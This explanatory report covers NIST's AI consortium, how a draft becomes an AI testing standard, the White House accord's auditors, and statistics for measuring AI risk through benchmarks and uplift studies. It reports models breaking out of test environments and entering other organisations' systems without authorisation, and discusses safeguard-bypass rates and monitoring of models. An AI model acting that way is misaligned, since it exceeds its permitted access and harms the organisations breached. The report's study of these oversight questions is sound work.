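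NIST's descriptions of the period are not entirely consistent. In March 2026 NIST listed a "re-envisioned" consortium under future work. Two months later, in the notice that renamed the consortium, it called the group's research activities "ongoing". In July it said it expected them to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests the group had not been working at full strength. Some members may have kept meeting. Their agreements evidently remained in force, because the March slides still list them among the center's partnerships, separately from the agreements that give the center access to developers' unreleased models.

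NIST continued its other AI work, including work on measurement, despite whatever held the consortium back. The consortium had no visible part in this work. NIST published the ARIA report in November 2025 and draft guidelines on automated evaluations in early 2026, and more than 1,700 people registered for a webinar on AI standards that March.

The membership figures are a poor guide to the consortium's activity. NIST reported more than 200 members in February 2024, more than 290 in December 2024, and more than 280 in March 2025. Its June 2025 leaflet, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, put the figure at over 290, and in May 2026 NIST again reported more than 280. The small changes may only mean that different offices copied different old numbers. Only the drop to about 190 entries on the October 2026 list is too large to explain this way.

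There are few public signs of what the task groups have done since August. NIST's *Search Publications by* listing for one of the ARIA researchers includes a planning manual, dated 18 September 2026, that sets out the components of an ARIA-style test for others to use. That is close to what the annotation group is supposed to support, but several people who wrote the manual also wrote the pilot report, and they could have done most of the work before the group restarted. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in late July that a NIST service called the AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. No public source connects this service to the consortium.

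The group was still called the NIST AI Consortium when NIST updated its application page on 20 October 2026.

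## How does a draft become a testing standard, and what gives it force?

A testing standard usually begins as an outline open to public comment, becomes a full draft, and then goes to a standards committee, where countries vote on it. The resulting standard is voluntary, but it gains force when others rely on it, for example when a buyer writes it into a contract, a court takes it as evidence of reasonable care, or a legislature refers to it in a law.

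### From outline to ballot

One of the consortium's six task groups works on NIST's proposed standard for AI testing. The draft is part of a pilot project that NIST announced in March 2025 in response to feedback from people with an interest in AI standards. They said that they needed the standards quickly, and that writing them required expertise from many people who do not normally sit on standards committees. A larger group usually takes longer to agree, so NIST consults widely first and then gives the committee a thorough "zero draft" to start from.

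NIST suggested four topics and used public comments to choose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and "testing, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV). It released an outline of the testing draft on 29 July 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). When NIST last updated its project page, a year later, it had still released only the outline.

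| Step | Who decides | Testing draft at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | NIST, after public suggestions | Done |
| Outline | NIST | Out since July 2025 |
| Zero draft, with further rounds of comment | NIST | No public text yet |
| Submission as a US proposal | INCITS/AI, a US committee | Ahead |
| Vote to start a project | Countries in the international subcommittee SC 42 | Ahead |
| Working drafts and committee drafts | SC 42's experts, then its member countries | Ahead |
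| Ballots on the near-final text | Member countries of ISO and IEC | Ahead |
| Publication | ISO and IEC | Ahead |

The documentation draft is further along. NIST released its full text in July 2026, took comments until 16 September, and said the next revision might be the last before submission.

Anyone can comment on a zero draft. On 12 September 2025, the last day for comments on the testing outline, NIST received letters from TechNet (2025), a trade group whose members include leading AI developers, and from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, wrote the same day (*Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology*, 2025).

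The consortium is therefore only one way to influence the text. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, lists four sources of input in a slide: the consortium, email, listening sessions organised by outside groups, and an AI standards coordination working group (Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*). Members of the task group may still have an advantage, since they can discuss the wording with NIST's staff over several months, while people who send written comments get one attempt per round. Members' influence is also harder to see, because NIST publishes written comments but not the consortium's discussions.

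NIST gives up control of the draft when it submits it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) names the recipient as INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI adopts the draft as a US proposal, SC 42's member countries vote on whether to start a project. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five countries must promise to send experts.

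The experts then write working drafts, and the member countries comment on a committee draft. They then vote on a "draft international standard", which passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A final ballot follows, but the committee can skip it if the previous ballot led to no technical changes.

Each country has one vote, so the United States cannot insist on NIST's wording. NIST expects to have no more influence at this stage than "a typical contributor" to a national delegation, and it does not plan to maintain the document. A consortium member that wants to keep a clause would have to send someone to INCITS/AI, or to another country's committee, to argue for it again.

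### What the testing standard would settle

NIST plans to make the proposed standard a general framework that helps an organisation choose its own tests. It will not contain a test that a model can pass or fail, because NIST says AI testing is changing too fast for a standard to specify technical details.

The framework starts with definitions. *Evaluation* is the broad term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. *Verification* is checking whether the product meets its specification, and *validation* is checking whether it suits its intended use. *Testing* is one of several evaluation methods and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

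Suppose a hospital orders a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments. The supplier can verify that the chatbot answers within two seconds and in four languages, as the order required. During validation, the hospital may then find that elderly patients misread the answers because the specification did not account for these patients. Validation depends on knowledge of the user, which a model's developer often lacks.

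Under a later clause, an organisation would move from its objectives to specific requirements, and then to a process for checking them. NIST puts individual methods, such as benchmarks and user interviews, in an appendix. If a consortium task group agreed on an excellent way to measure whether a chatbot consistently refuses dangerous requests, the method would probably appear as an illustration in the appendix, or in a separate standard.

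This limits how much the standard could help with the problem the consortium exists to solve. Two developers could follow it, choose different tests, and still publish results that nobody can compare. But they would at least use the same terms and have to explain their choices. NIST notes that people in AI use even a common term like "red teaming" inconsistently, and in ways that conflict with its use in other fields.

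Much will also depend on how many of its clauses are requirements. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation can ignore and still conform. Requirements would therefore give an auditor much more to check. NIST's other draft, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), asks reviewers which parts of its templates to treat as required, which as recommended and which as mere suggestions.

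### Why NIST hands the draft to a private committee

The United States relies on private organisations to develop standards, whereas in many countries a national body with official status leads the work. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 supports this arrangement by requiring federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why.

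The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits the US groups that write standards and represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It does not write standards itself. INCITS, one of the accredited groups, covers information technology and has a committee for artificial intelligence, INCITS/AI. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, provides INCITS's secretariat.

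ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI standards that apply across industries, including ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. None of these bodies is part of the consortium's formal structure, although ANSI relayed its call for members in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

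The private route has practical advantages. Engineers who will have to apply a standard can point out requirements that do not work, and companies are more likely to adopt a document they helped write. An international standard is also more likely than an American one to be adopted abroad. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments that regulate products should generally base their technical rules on relevant international standards, so a clause that SC 42 adopts could become law in a country that would never copy a NIST document.

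The disadvantage is that committee work takes time and money, which favours large developers, as it does in the consortium. A group that wrote one letter to NIST may not be able to follow the draft through years of committee meetings. Wide consultation on a zero draft only partly makes up for this, because the committee can rewrite the resulting draft. ISO also usually charges for its standards, while NIST's drafts are free to download.

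### Guidance under NIST's own name

NIST can also publish guidance itself, without a ballot, and it released three drafts of such guidance within a month at the end of 2026. The first (NIST, 2026) came out on 9 November and classifies attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and defences against those attacks. NIST staff drew on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. Comments on this draft close on 18 December. The center's draft on measuring uplift followed on 24 November, and the draft successor to NIST's risk management framework on 9 December.

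Outsiders can comment on these drafts as they can on a zero draft, but NIST decides what to change and when to publish, so it can act faster and be more specific. The uplift draft, for example, covers a single kind of evaluation, which would be a narrow topic for an international committee. NIST can also revise the document at any time.

That freedom also makes NIST's guidance less stable. A new administration can have NIST rewrite it, as NIST's changes of vocabulary since 2025 show, but cannot rewrite an ISO standard without persuading other countries. A company that plans its testing programme several years ahead may therefore prefer the ISO standard, even though it takes longer to produce.

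The two routes also influence each other. NIST intends its classification of attacks to inform other standards by providing a common vocabulary. Once such a document is final, a standards committee can borrow from it, and so can a buyer or legislature that does not want to wait for the committee.

### What makes a voluntary document matter

**Government purchasing** can turn NIST's advice into an obligation by making it a condition of a contract. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that handle certain sensitive defence information to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171 on protecting it. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification programme to check that contractors comply.

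Federal agencies have also begun to set conditions for the AI they buy. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies to write its "unbiased AI principles" into contracts for large language models. Agencies must also ask sellers for certain documents, which can include the kinds of model, system or data cards for which the consortium plans to write templates. Once those templates exist, the budget office could cite them, which would give every company that wanted federal business a reason to fill them in.

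**Private contracts** can spread the obligation further. The same Pentagon clause requires a contractor to include it in subcontracts that involve the protected information, so a small supplier may have to follow NIST's advice without dealing with the government. Regulated buyers can also pass demands on to their suppliers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, covering testing, independent challenge and the risks of outside vendors (OCC (2026)). A bank facing an examiner's questions about a purchased model will probably ask the vendor for evidence, and a common testing standard would let the vendor prepare that evidence once for all its customers.

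**Insurance** can give a standard force through the price and terms of cover. From January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Such an exclusion applies however well a company does on tests, but an insurer that trusted a particular test could instead offer cover, or a lower premium, to companies that passed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has taken this approach with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Insurers may not wait for a public standard, and companies that have paid for audits against a private one may be reluctant to switch.

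**Negligence law** allows someone who suffers harm to argue that a company failed to take reasonable care. Courts can consider published standards and industry practice when deciding what was reasonable, but they are not bound by either. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the federal appeals court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

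By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could use a widely known test as evidence against an AI developer that ignored it. Running the test would help a developer show that it took care, but would not guarantee that it won the case, particularly if its staff knew of a danger that the test missed.

**State law** can give credit for following NIST's framework. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, the state's attorney general can sue over certain harmful uses of AI. A company has a defence if it both discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires by revising a document it describes as voluntary.

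California uses disclosure instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect the same day, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers do not have to adopt any particular standard, but they can be fined for breaking their own framework.

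European Union law provides the clearest legal reward for following a standard. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements if it meets a harmonised standard that covers them. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and this *presumption of conformity* applies only after the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company can use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

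The Commission does not have to accept everything a committee writes. In January 2025 it listed EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for internet-connected radio equipment, but withheld the presumption of conformity where a manufacturer lets users go without a password. Europe's AI standards are running late. An ISO standard based on NIST's draft would bring the presumption only after the European standards bodies adopted it and the Commission listed it.

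Most of these mechanisms need a document with definite requirements. A buyer can write SP 800-171 into a contract because the contractor can check its systems against a list. The planned testing standard would be closer to a framework for choosing one's own tests, which is much harder to enforce.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signing the accord is separate from joining the consortium and does not by itself give the center access to any company's models.

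*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. First, each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

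Real incidents supported the concern about break-ins. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, and Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The accord creates no legal duties, but its text leaves open the possibility that the measures will later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

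The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on dates with the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance.

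An auditor checks a company's conduct against a set of criteria, but the accord's published terms do not identify one. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, which could produce six different sets. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they might write a common set. Either way, the audited companies would write the standards. None of the dated commitments gives a role to NIST, the center or the consortium.

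An auditor who wanted outside criteria would have a few documents to choose from, none of them designed for this job:

| Document | Who writes it | Status in December 2026 | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety framework | The company | Varies by company | Whether the company keeps its own promises |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | SC 42 | Published in 2023 | Whether the company manages its AI work in an orderly way |
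| NIST's risk management framework | NIST | First version available, second in draft | Whether the company addresses each of the four functions |
| The guideline on measuring uplift | The center | Draft, open for comment | How well the company ran one kind of evaluation |
| The standard on AI testing | NIST, then SC 42 | No full draft at the last public update | Little until a full text exists |

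The first row is the most likely starting point, because the company's framework already exists and matches its controls. But the public may learn little from an audit against that framework, even if the audit is accurate. Suppose one developer's only control on hacking is a single test before each release, while another watches its models throughout training. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls work as designed. The two reports would look the same, although the second company is far more likely to notice a model breaking out of a test environment during training.

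The auditors' job is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. But in the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Checking controls mostly involves reading records, interviewing staff and repeating a sample of the company's checks. Monitoring a model's safety would require continuing access to the model and the skill to test it. A traditional audit firm may be good at checking controls but unable to monitor a model.

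TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord also specifies no consequences for a company that falls short. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

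Desai (2026), who heads an audit firm, also criticises the deal in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune. She sees a "giant loophole" and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair. Accreditation could help show that an auditor is competent, but the auditor would still need criteria to audit against.

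Financial auditing faced the same problem. Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* notes that companies commonly assess their financial reporting controls against recognised criteria such as the COSO framework. COSO is a private group of accounting and finance associations, so private authorship is not necessarily a weakness. But the US securities regulator requires public companies to use a recognised framework from a body that circulated it widely for public comment. A separate board, which Congress created in 2002, sets rules for how auditors work. The accord has no equivalent requirement or board.

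There is a reasonable case for starting audits before shared standards exist. The companies' models were escaping from test environments in 2026, and an international testing standard was years away. A finding that a company's monitoring was switched off for a week is useful under any criteria. The first audits could also show which controls an outsider can check, which could help a task group write a shared method. That would only happen if the companies let their auditors share what they learn, which the announced terms don't require.

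The accord could still gain some legal force through older laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could be violating it. A claim that a company's controls meet "minimum internal standards" would be much harder to challenge, because the company can decide how low the minimum is and may never publish it.

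## When is a test of AI risk a sound measurement?

A test of AI risk is a sound measurement if its score rises and falls with the risk, the tester knows how large the error could be, and other laboratories get about the same result when they run it. An auditor would want all three before relying on a score, but a test can have one without the others. For example, a chemistry quiz may give nearly the same score every time and still be a poor guide to whether a model would help someone cause harm.

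### Does the score track the risk?

A test is *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures. Validity depends on both the test and its use, so the same set of questions could be a valid measure of how much chemistry a model knows but not of how dangerous it is.

A test of dangerous capability should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools someone already has, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The tester has to name the harmful outcome, the person who might cause it and what that person can already do. Then the tester looks for the obstacle the model removes or weakens, and for any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise.

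A benchmark made up mostly of textbook questions can rank models in the wrong order of risk. Suppose one model can recite every fact in a standard textbook, while another recalls fewer facts but is good at working out why an experiment keeps failing. The benchmark would score the first model higher, even though it adds little for anyone who owns the textbook. The second model may remove the obstacle that was holding an unskilled person back.

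A test can also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied tests of biology that has both beneficial and harmful uses. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They found that many tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. An overall average can hide such gains. If every model solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 12 of the other 20 where its predecessor solved 4, it solves three times as many hard tasks, but its overall score rises only from 84 to 92.

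OpenAI faced the same problem of interpretation when it tested for a benefit. Its MedChemBench, released in November 2026, has 99 questions based on 117 papers and patents on drug chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The model scored 95.4% on molecular structure but only about half that the test allowed on choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. OpenAI cautioned that the results don't establish whether a model can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions. It also could not rule out that the models had already seen the published material. Tests for harm should be read with the same caution, because a high score on a written test of hazardous chemistry doesn't establish that a model can help someone make a weapon, though it may be a good reason to investigate further.

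### DualChem and the questions that models flag

DualChem is a benchmark for chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, released it on 28 October 2026. Scale built it under a CRADA, separate from the consortium's agreement, that it signed with the center in February 2025. Experts from the center and elsewhere in government advised on the benchmark's scope and how to classify its questions.

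Chemists wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are realistic ones about designing, making, purifying and validating substances, unlike the openly harmful requests often used in other safety tests. The same answer could help a graduate student or someone with bad intentions. Scale tested more than 30 models on these questions. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports that their average accuracy was about 50% and the best was about 67%.

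Scale keeps the questions as held-out data, so outside chemists cannot check whether they concern the steps that would actually stop someone.

The models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that this surprised her most (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). She had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

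Answering a flagged question can be appropriate, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have ordinary reasons, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists. The missing relationship is more worrying than the number of answers, because it suggests that the models' recognition of risk has little effect on what they do. Making the models act on their own ratings of how serious a question is might not help much, because Sehwag also reports that these ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A model that followed them would often refuse the wrong questions.

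Refusals also make accuracy harder to interpret. If a tester counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that answers every question and gets half right will score 50%, the same as a model that refuses 40% of the questions and gets five-sixths of the rest right. The second model has more knowledge of chemistry, and someone who found a way around its refusals could get more help from it.

Even if the model never refused, 67% accuracy would not mean a 67% chance of harm, because a harmful project would involve many steps. If it needed ten correct answers in a row, each with an independent 67% chance, the model would supply all ten only about 2% of the time. But a person could ask again, check an answer against a book or notice a failed experiment, which would raise the chance of success. The person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid being caught.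 DualChem accuracy covers none of these factors, so it is a better measure of one ingredient of risk than of the overall risk.

### How far chance could move the score

The best model's score would have been a little different if Scale's chemists had written a different 600 questions of the same kind. The *standard error* measures how far chance of this sort typically moves a score. For an accuracy of 67% on 600 questions, with one answer to each, it is:

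√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or 3.8 points here, so the model's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 63% and 71%. The true accuracy is more likely to be a little below 67% than above it, because the top score among 30 models is usually partly due to luck.

A tester needs many more questions to tell two similar models apart. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% *power*). The values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula below correspond to these two choices. If each model answers its own separate set of questions, the number needed per model to detect a gap of 2 points is:

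(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 / 0.02² ≈ 8,700

With 600 questions each, the tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 7.6 points or more.

The tester needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. An unusually hard set then lowers both scores, and the gap depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The share of those questions replaces 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 in the formula. If that share is 10%, with one model alone right on 6% and the other on 4%, about 2,000 questions are enough. If it is 20% and the gap is still two points, the tester needs about 3,900. DualChem's 600 questions would be too few in either case.

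Comparing many models can also produce false differences. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so even if all thirty were equally good, a tester who used the 5% rule on every pair could still expect to report about 22 differences. Small gaps in a ranking therefore deserve little attention. On MedChemBench, OpenAI's three best listed models scored 84.5%, 83.3% and 82.0%. With only 99 questions, the standard error of each score could be as large as about 3.6 points, so their order may well be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2%, which is too far below them for luck to explain the gap.

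These intervals account only for random variation in which questions were chosen and how the model answered. A larger benchmark would narrow the interval around a score but would not make chemistry questions a better measure of danger.

### Two meanings of accuracy

The right margin of error depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the document, warns that evaluators often report one figure without saying which kind of accuracy it measures. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

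The DualChem interval of 3.8 points in each direction is for generalized accuracy. Suppose the best model always answers 60% of the 600 questions correctly, always gets 26% wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 14%. Its average accuracy is 67%. For accuracy on these exact questions, the only uncertainty comes from that 14%, so the interval is about 1.5 points in each direction.

Asking every question ten times and averaging the results would cut that interval to about half a point. But the interval for generalized accuracy would shrink only from 3.8 points to about 3.5, because the test would still have only 600 questions. If a developer runs a small test many times and reports a tiny margin of error, that margin may be accurate for the questions on the test but much too small for questions outside it.

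Generalized accuracy also depends on what "similar questions" means. The interval describes accuracy on other questions that chemists like Scale's might write. It does not describe accuracy on the requests of people planning harm, because the chemists did not draw their questions at random from those requests, and nobody has a list of them.

NIST recommends considering a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the odds that an AI model answers a question correctly depend on the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the tester estimates both from the results of many AI models. This method requires more assumptions than a plain average, some of which the tester can check. When the assumptions hold, it gives a more precise estimate.

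NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both of two sets of tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. When the same question was repeated, their results varied more on the logic tasks than on the table tasks. This variation matters for safety because someone who keeps asking a particular question will soon get a dangerous answer if the model gives one a fifth of the time, but won't if the model never gives one.

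The analysis also showed that the difficulty labels a benchmark's human writers assigned were only weakly related to what was difficult for the models. The experts who write a risk test may likewise misjudge which questions will be difficult for a model.

### How the tester's choices change a score

Even when two laboratories give a model the same questions, each still has to decide how to ask them, what help and how many attempts to allow, and who grades the answers.

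**The prompt**, the text that accompanies a question, can change the result. If a tester says that the request comes from a university laboratory, a model may answer a question it would otherwise have refused. If the tester requires a one-word answer, the model may not have room to work through a calculation. The amount of reasoning also matters. IT之家 reports that models scored higher on MedChemBench when OpenAI raised their reasoning setting.

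**Tools** such as web search or a program for running calculations can make up for things a model doesn't know or can't do reliably by itself. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored about 25% without tools and about 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. A test without tools may be a fair measure of the model alone, but it will underestimate what someone can do with a product that includes them.

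**The number of attempts** has a large effect on tests of safeguards. The security company Gray Swan measures the chance that someone seeking help with chemical weapons will break through a model's safeguards in a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance in one attempt:

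| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |

The models differ fourfold after one attempt but less than twofold after fifty. Real attempts are not independent, however. If the safeguards fail on only a few unusual requests, repeating other requests will achieve little, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the table indicates. A tester should therefore also measure success over many attempts, unless the provider can detect and block people who keep trying.

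**The grader** may be a person, a program or another AI model, and two graders can report different totals for the same answers. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful. A strict grader that catches 90% of these, but also marks 5% of the harmless answers as harmful, will report 135 harmful answers. A lenient grader that catches 70% and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones will report 79. The people who judged conversations in NIST's ARIA pilot often could not tell whether a chatbot had broken a rule about recipes or television plots, so even careful human graders need clear rules and a check on how often they agree.

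For most of these choices, the right setting depends on the purpose of the test. Someone estimating the worst a determined attacker could do will want strong prompts, every tool and many attempts, while a hospital buying a chatbot will want it tested with the settings its patients will use.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory runs the same test on the same model several times with the same settings. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories run it. Metrologists connect the two through variance, the square of the standard deviation:

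reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose the results within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. The reproducibility variance is 3² + 2² = 13, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Results from two laboratories could easily differ by up to 10 points even though the model had not changed. Two results from the same laboratory would usually be within 5.5 points of each other.

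One laboratory cannot remove this problem by repeating the test. If it averaged 100 runs, its repeatability variance would fall from 4 to 0.04, but the between-laboratory variance would still be 9. Its result would look precise but could still differ from other laboratories' results by several points. A developer free to choose among laboratories could also pick the one whose practices gave the most favorable score.

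Measuring the variance within and between laboratories requires several laboratories to test the same version of a model, each more than once. They could first use their own settings and then a common set. If the between-laboratory variance almost disappeared with common settings, most of the disagreement would have come from differences in settings, and a written method could prevent it by specifying them. If the variance remained, the laboratories would have to look for something else the method did not specify, such as how graders treat a partly correct answer.

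NIST tries to reduce these differences in AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an initial draft from January 2026. Automated benchmarks are tests that a computer can run and score without a person. The draft divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside testing organisations. NIST based it partly on the center's experience of testing advanced models with leading US companies.

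NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but are useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. For example, a tester could run a benchmark on each new version of a model and reserve expensive studies with human participants for versions whose scores jump. This works only if the changes that matter affect the benchmark score.

Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective. This criticism is consistent with NIST's findings on the table and logic questions. Measuring reliability takes more work because testers have to repeat questions and vary their wording, but for an agent that acts without supervision, an occasional serious failure may matter more than average performance.

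### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises that show why agreement between laboratories is difficult. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented information missing from a text it was given.

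The next exercise, which ended in early 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Participants tested two models with freely available weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. AI graders and human reviewers disagreed about some answers, and the reliability of the AI graders also varied.

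If a model's results on such a test differ between two languages, the model may be less safe in one of them, the translation may have made a request sound more or less threatening, or the graders may have applied the rules differently. Adding a language requires a new translation and usually new human graders, so all three can change at once. To separate these causes, the institutes would need to translate the same prompts at least twice and have several sets of graders mark some of the same answers.

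The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, and put less weight on the models' scores. Testing agents involves many more choices, because the tester has to decide which tools an agent gets, how long it can work and what its simulated environment contains. An agent may also fail because a website in that environment is broken, and a careless tester could record the failure as evidence that the model is safe.

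These exercises do not seem to have produced an estimate of how much results vary between laboratories, although participants learned a good deal about why they vary. A government that receives a score from another country's institute therefore still cannot attach a margin of error for the change of laboratory. The network's later guidance, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results, and refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2, for the special problems of testing agents.

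### Measuring what people can do with a model

An uplift study comes closer to measuring risk than a benchmark does, because it tests how well people perform with and without a model. In the DualChem research, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry correctly answered about 32% of the questions they attempted without a model and about 48% with one, an uplift of 16 percentage points. Their score with a model was roughly the average score of the models working alone, and well below the score of the best one. The participants may have had a weaker model, or they may not have used a good one to full effect.

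NIST addresses this kind of research in the center's draft guideline on uplift, SP 2400-801. Such a study involves several decisions that can change its result.

**The control group** determines what the uplift is measured against. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. If the control group had lacked internet access, the researchers would have credited the model with facts anyone could find with a search engine. Random assignment is just as important, because people who volunteer to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't. Keeping AI out of the control group is also getting harder, since search engines now include AI-written answers and many participants already use AI every day. If the control group can use an older model, the study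 measures only what the new one adds.

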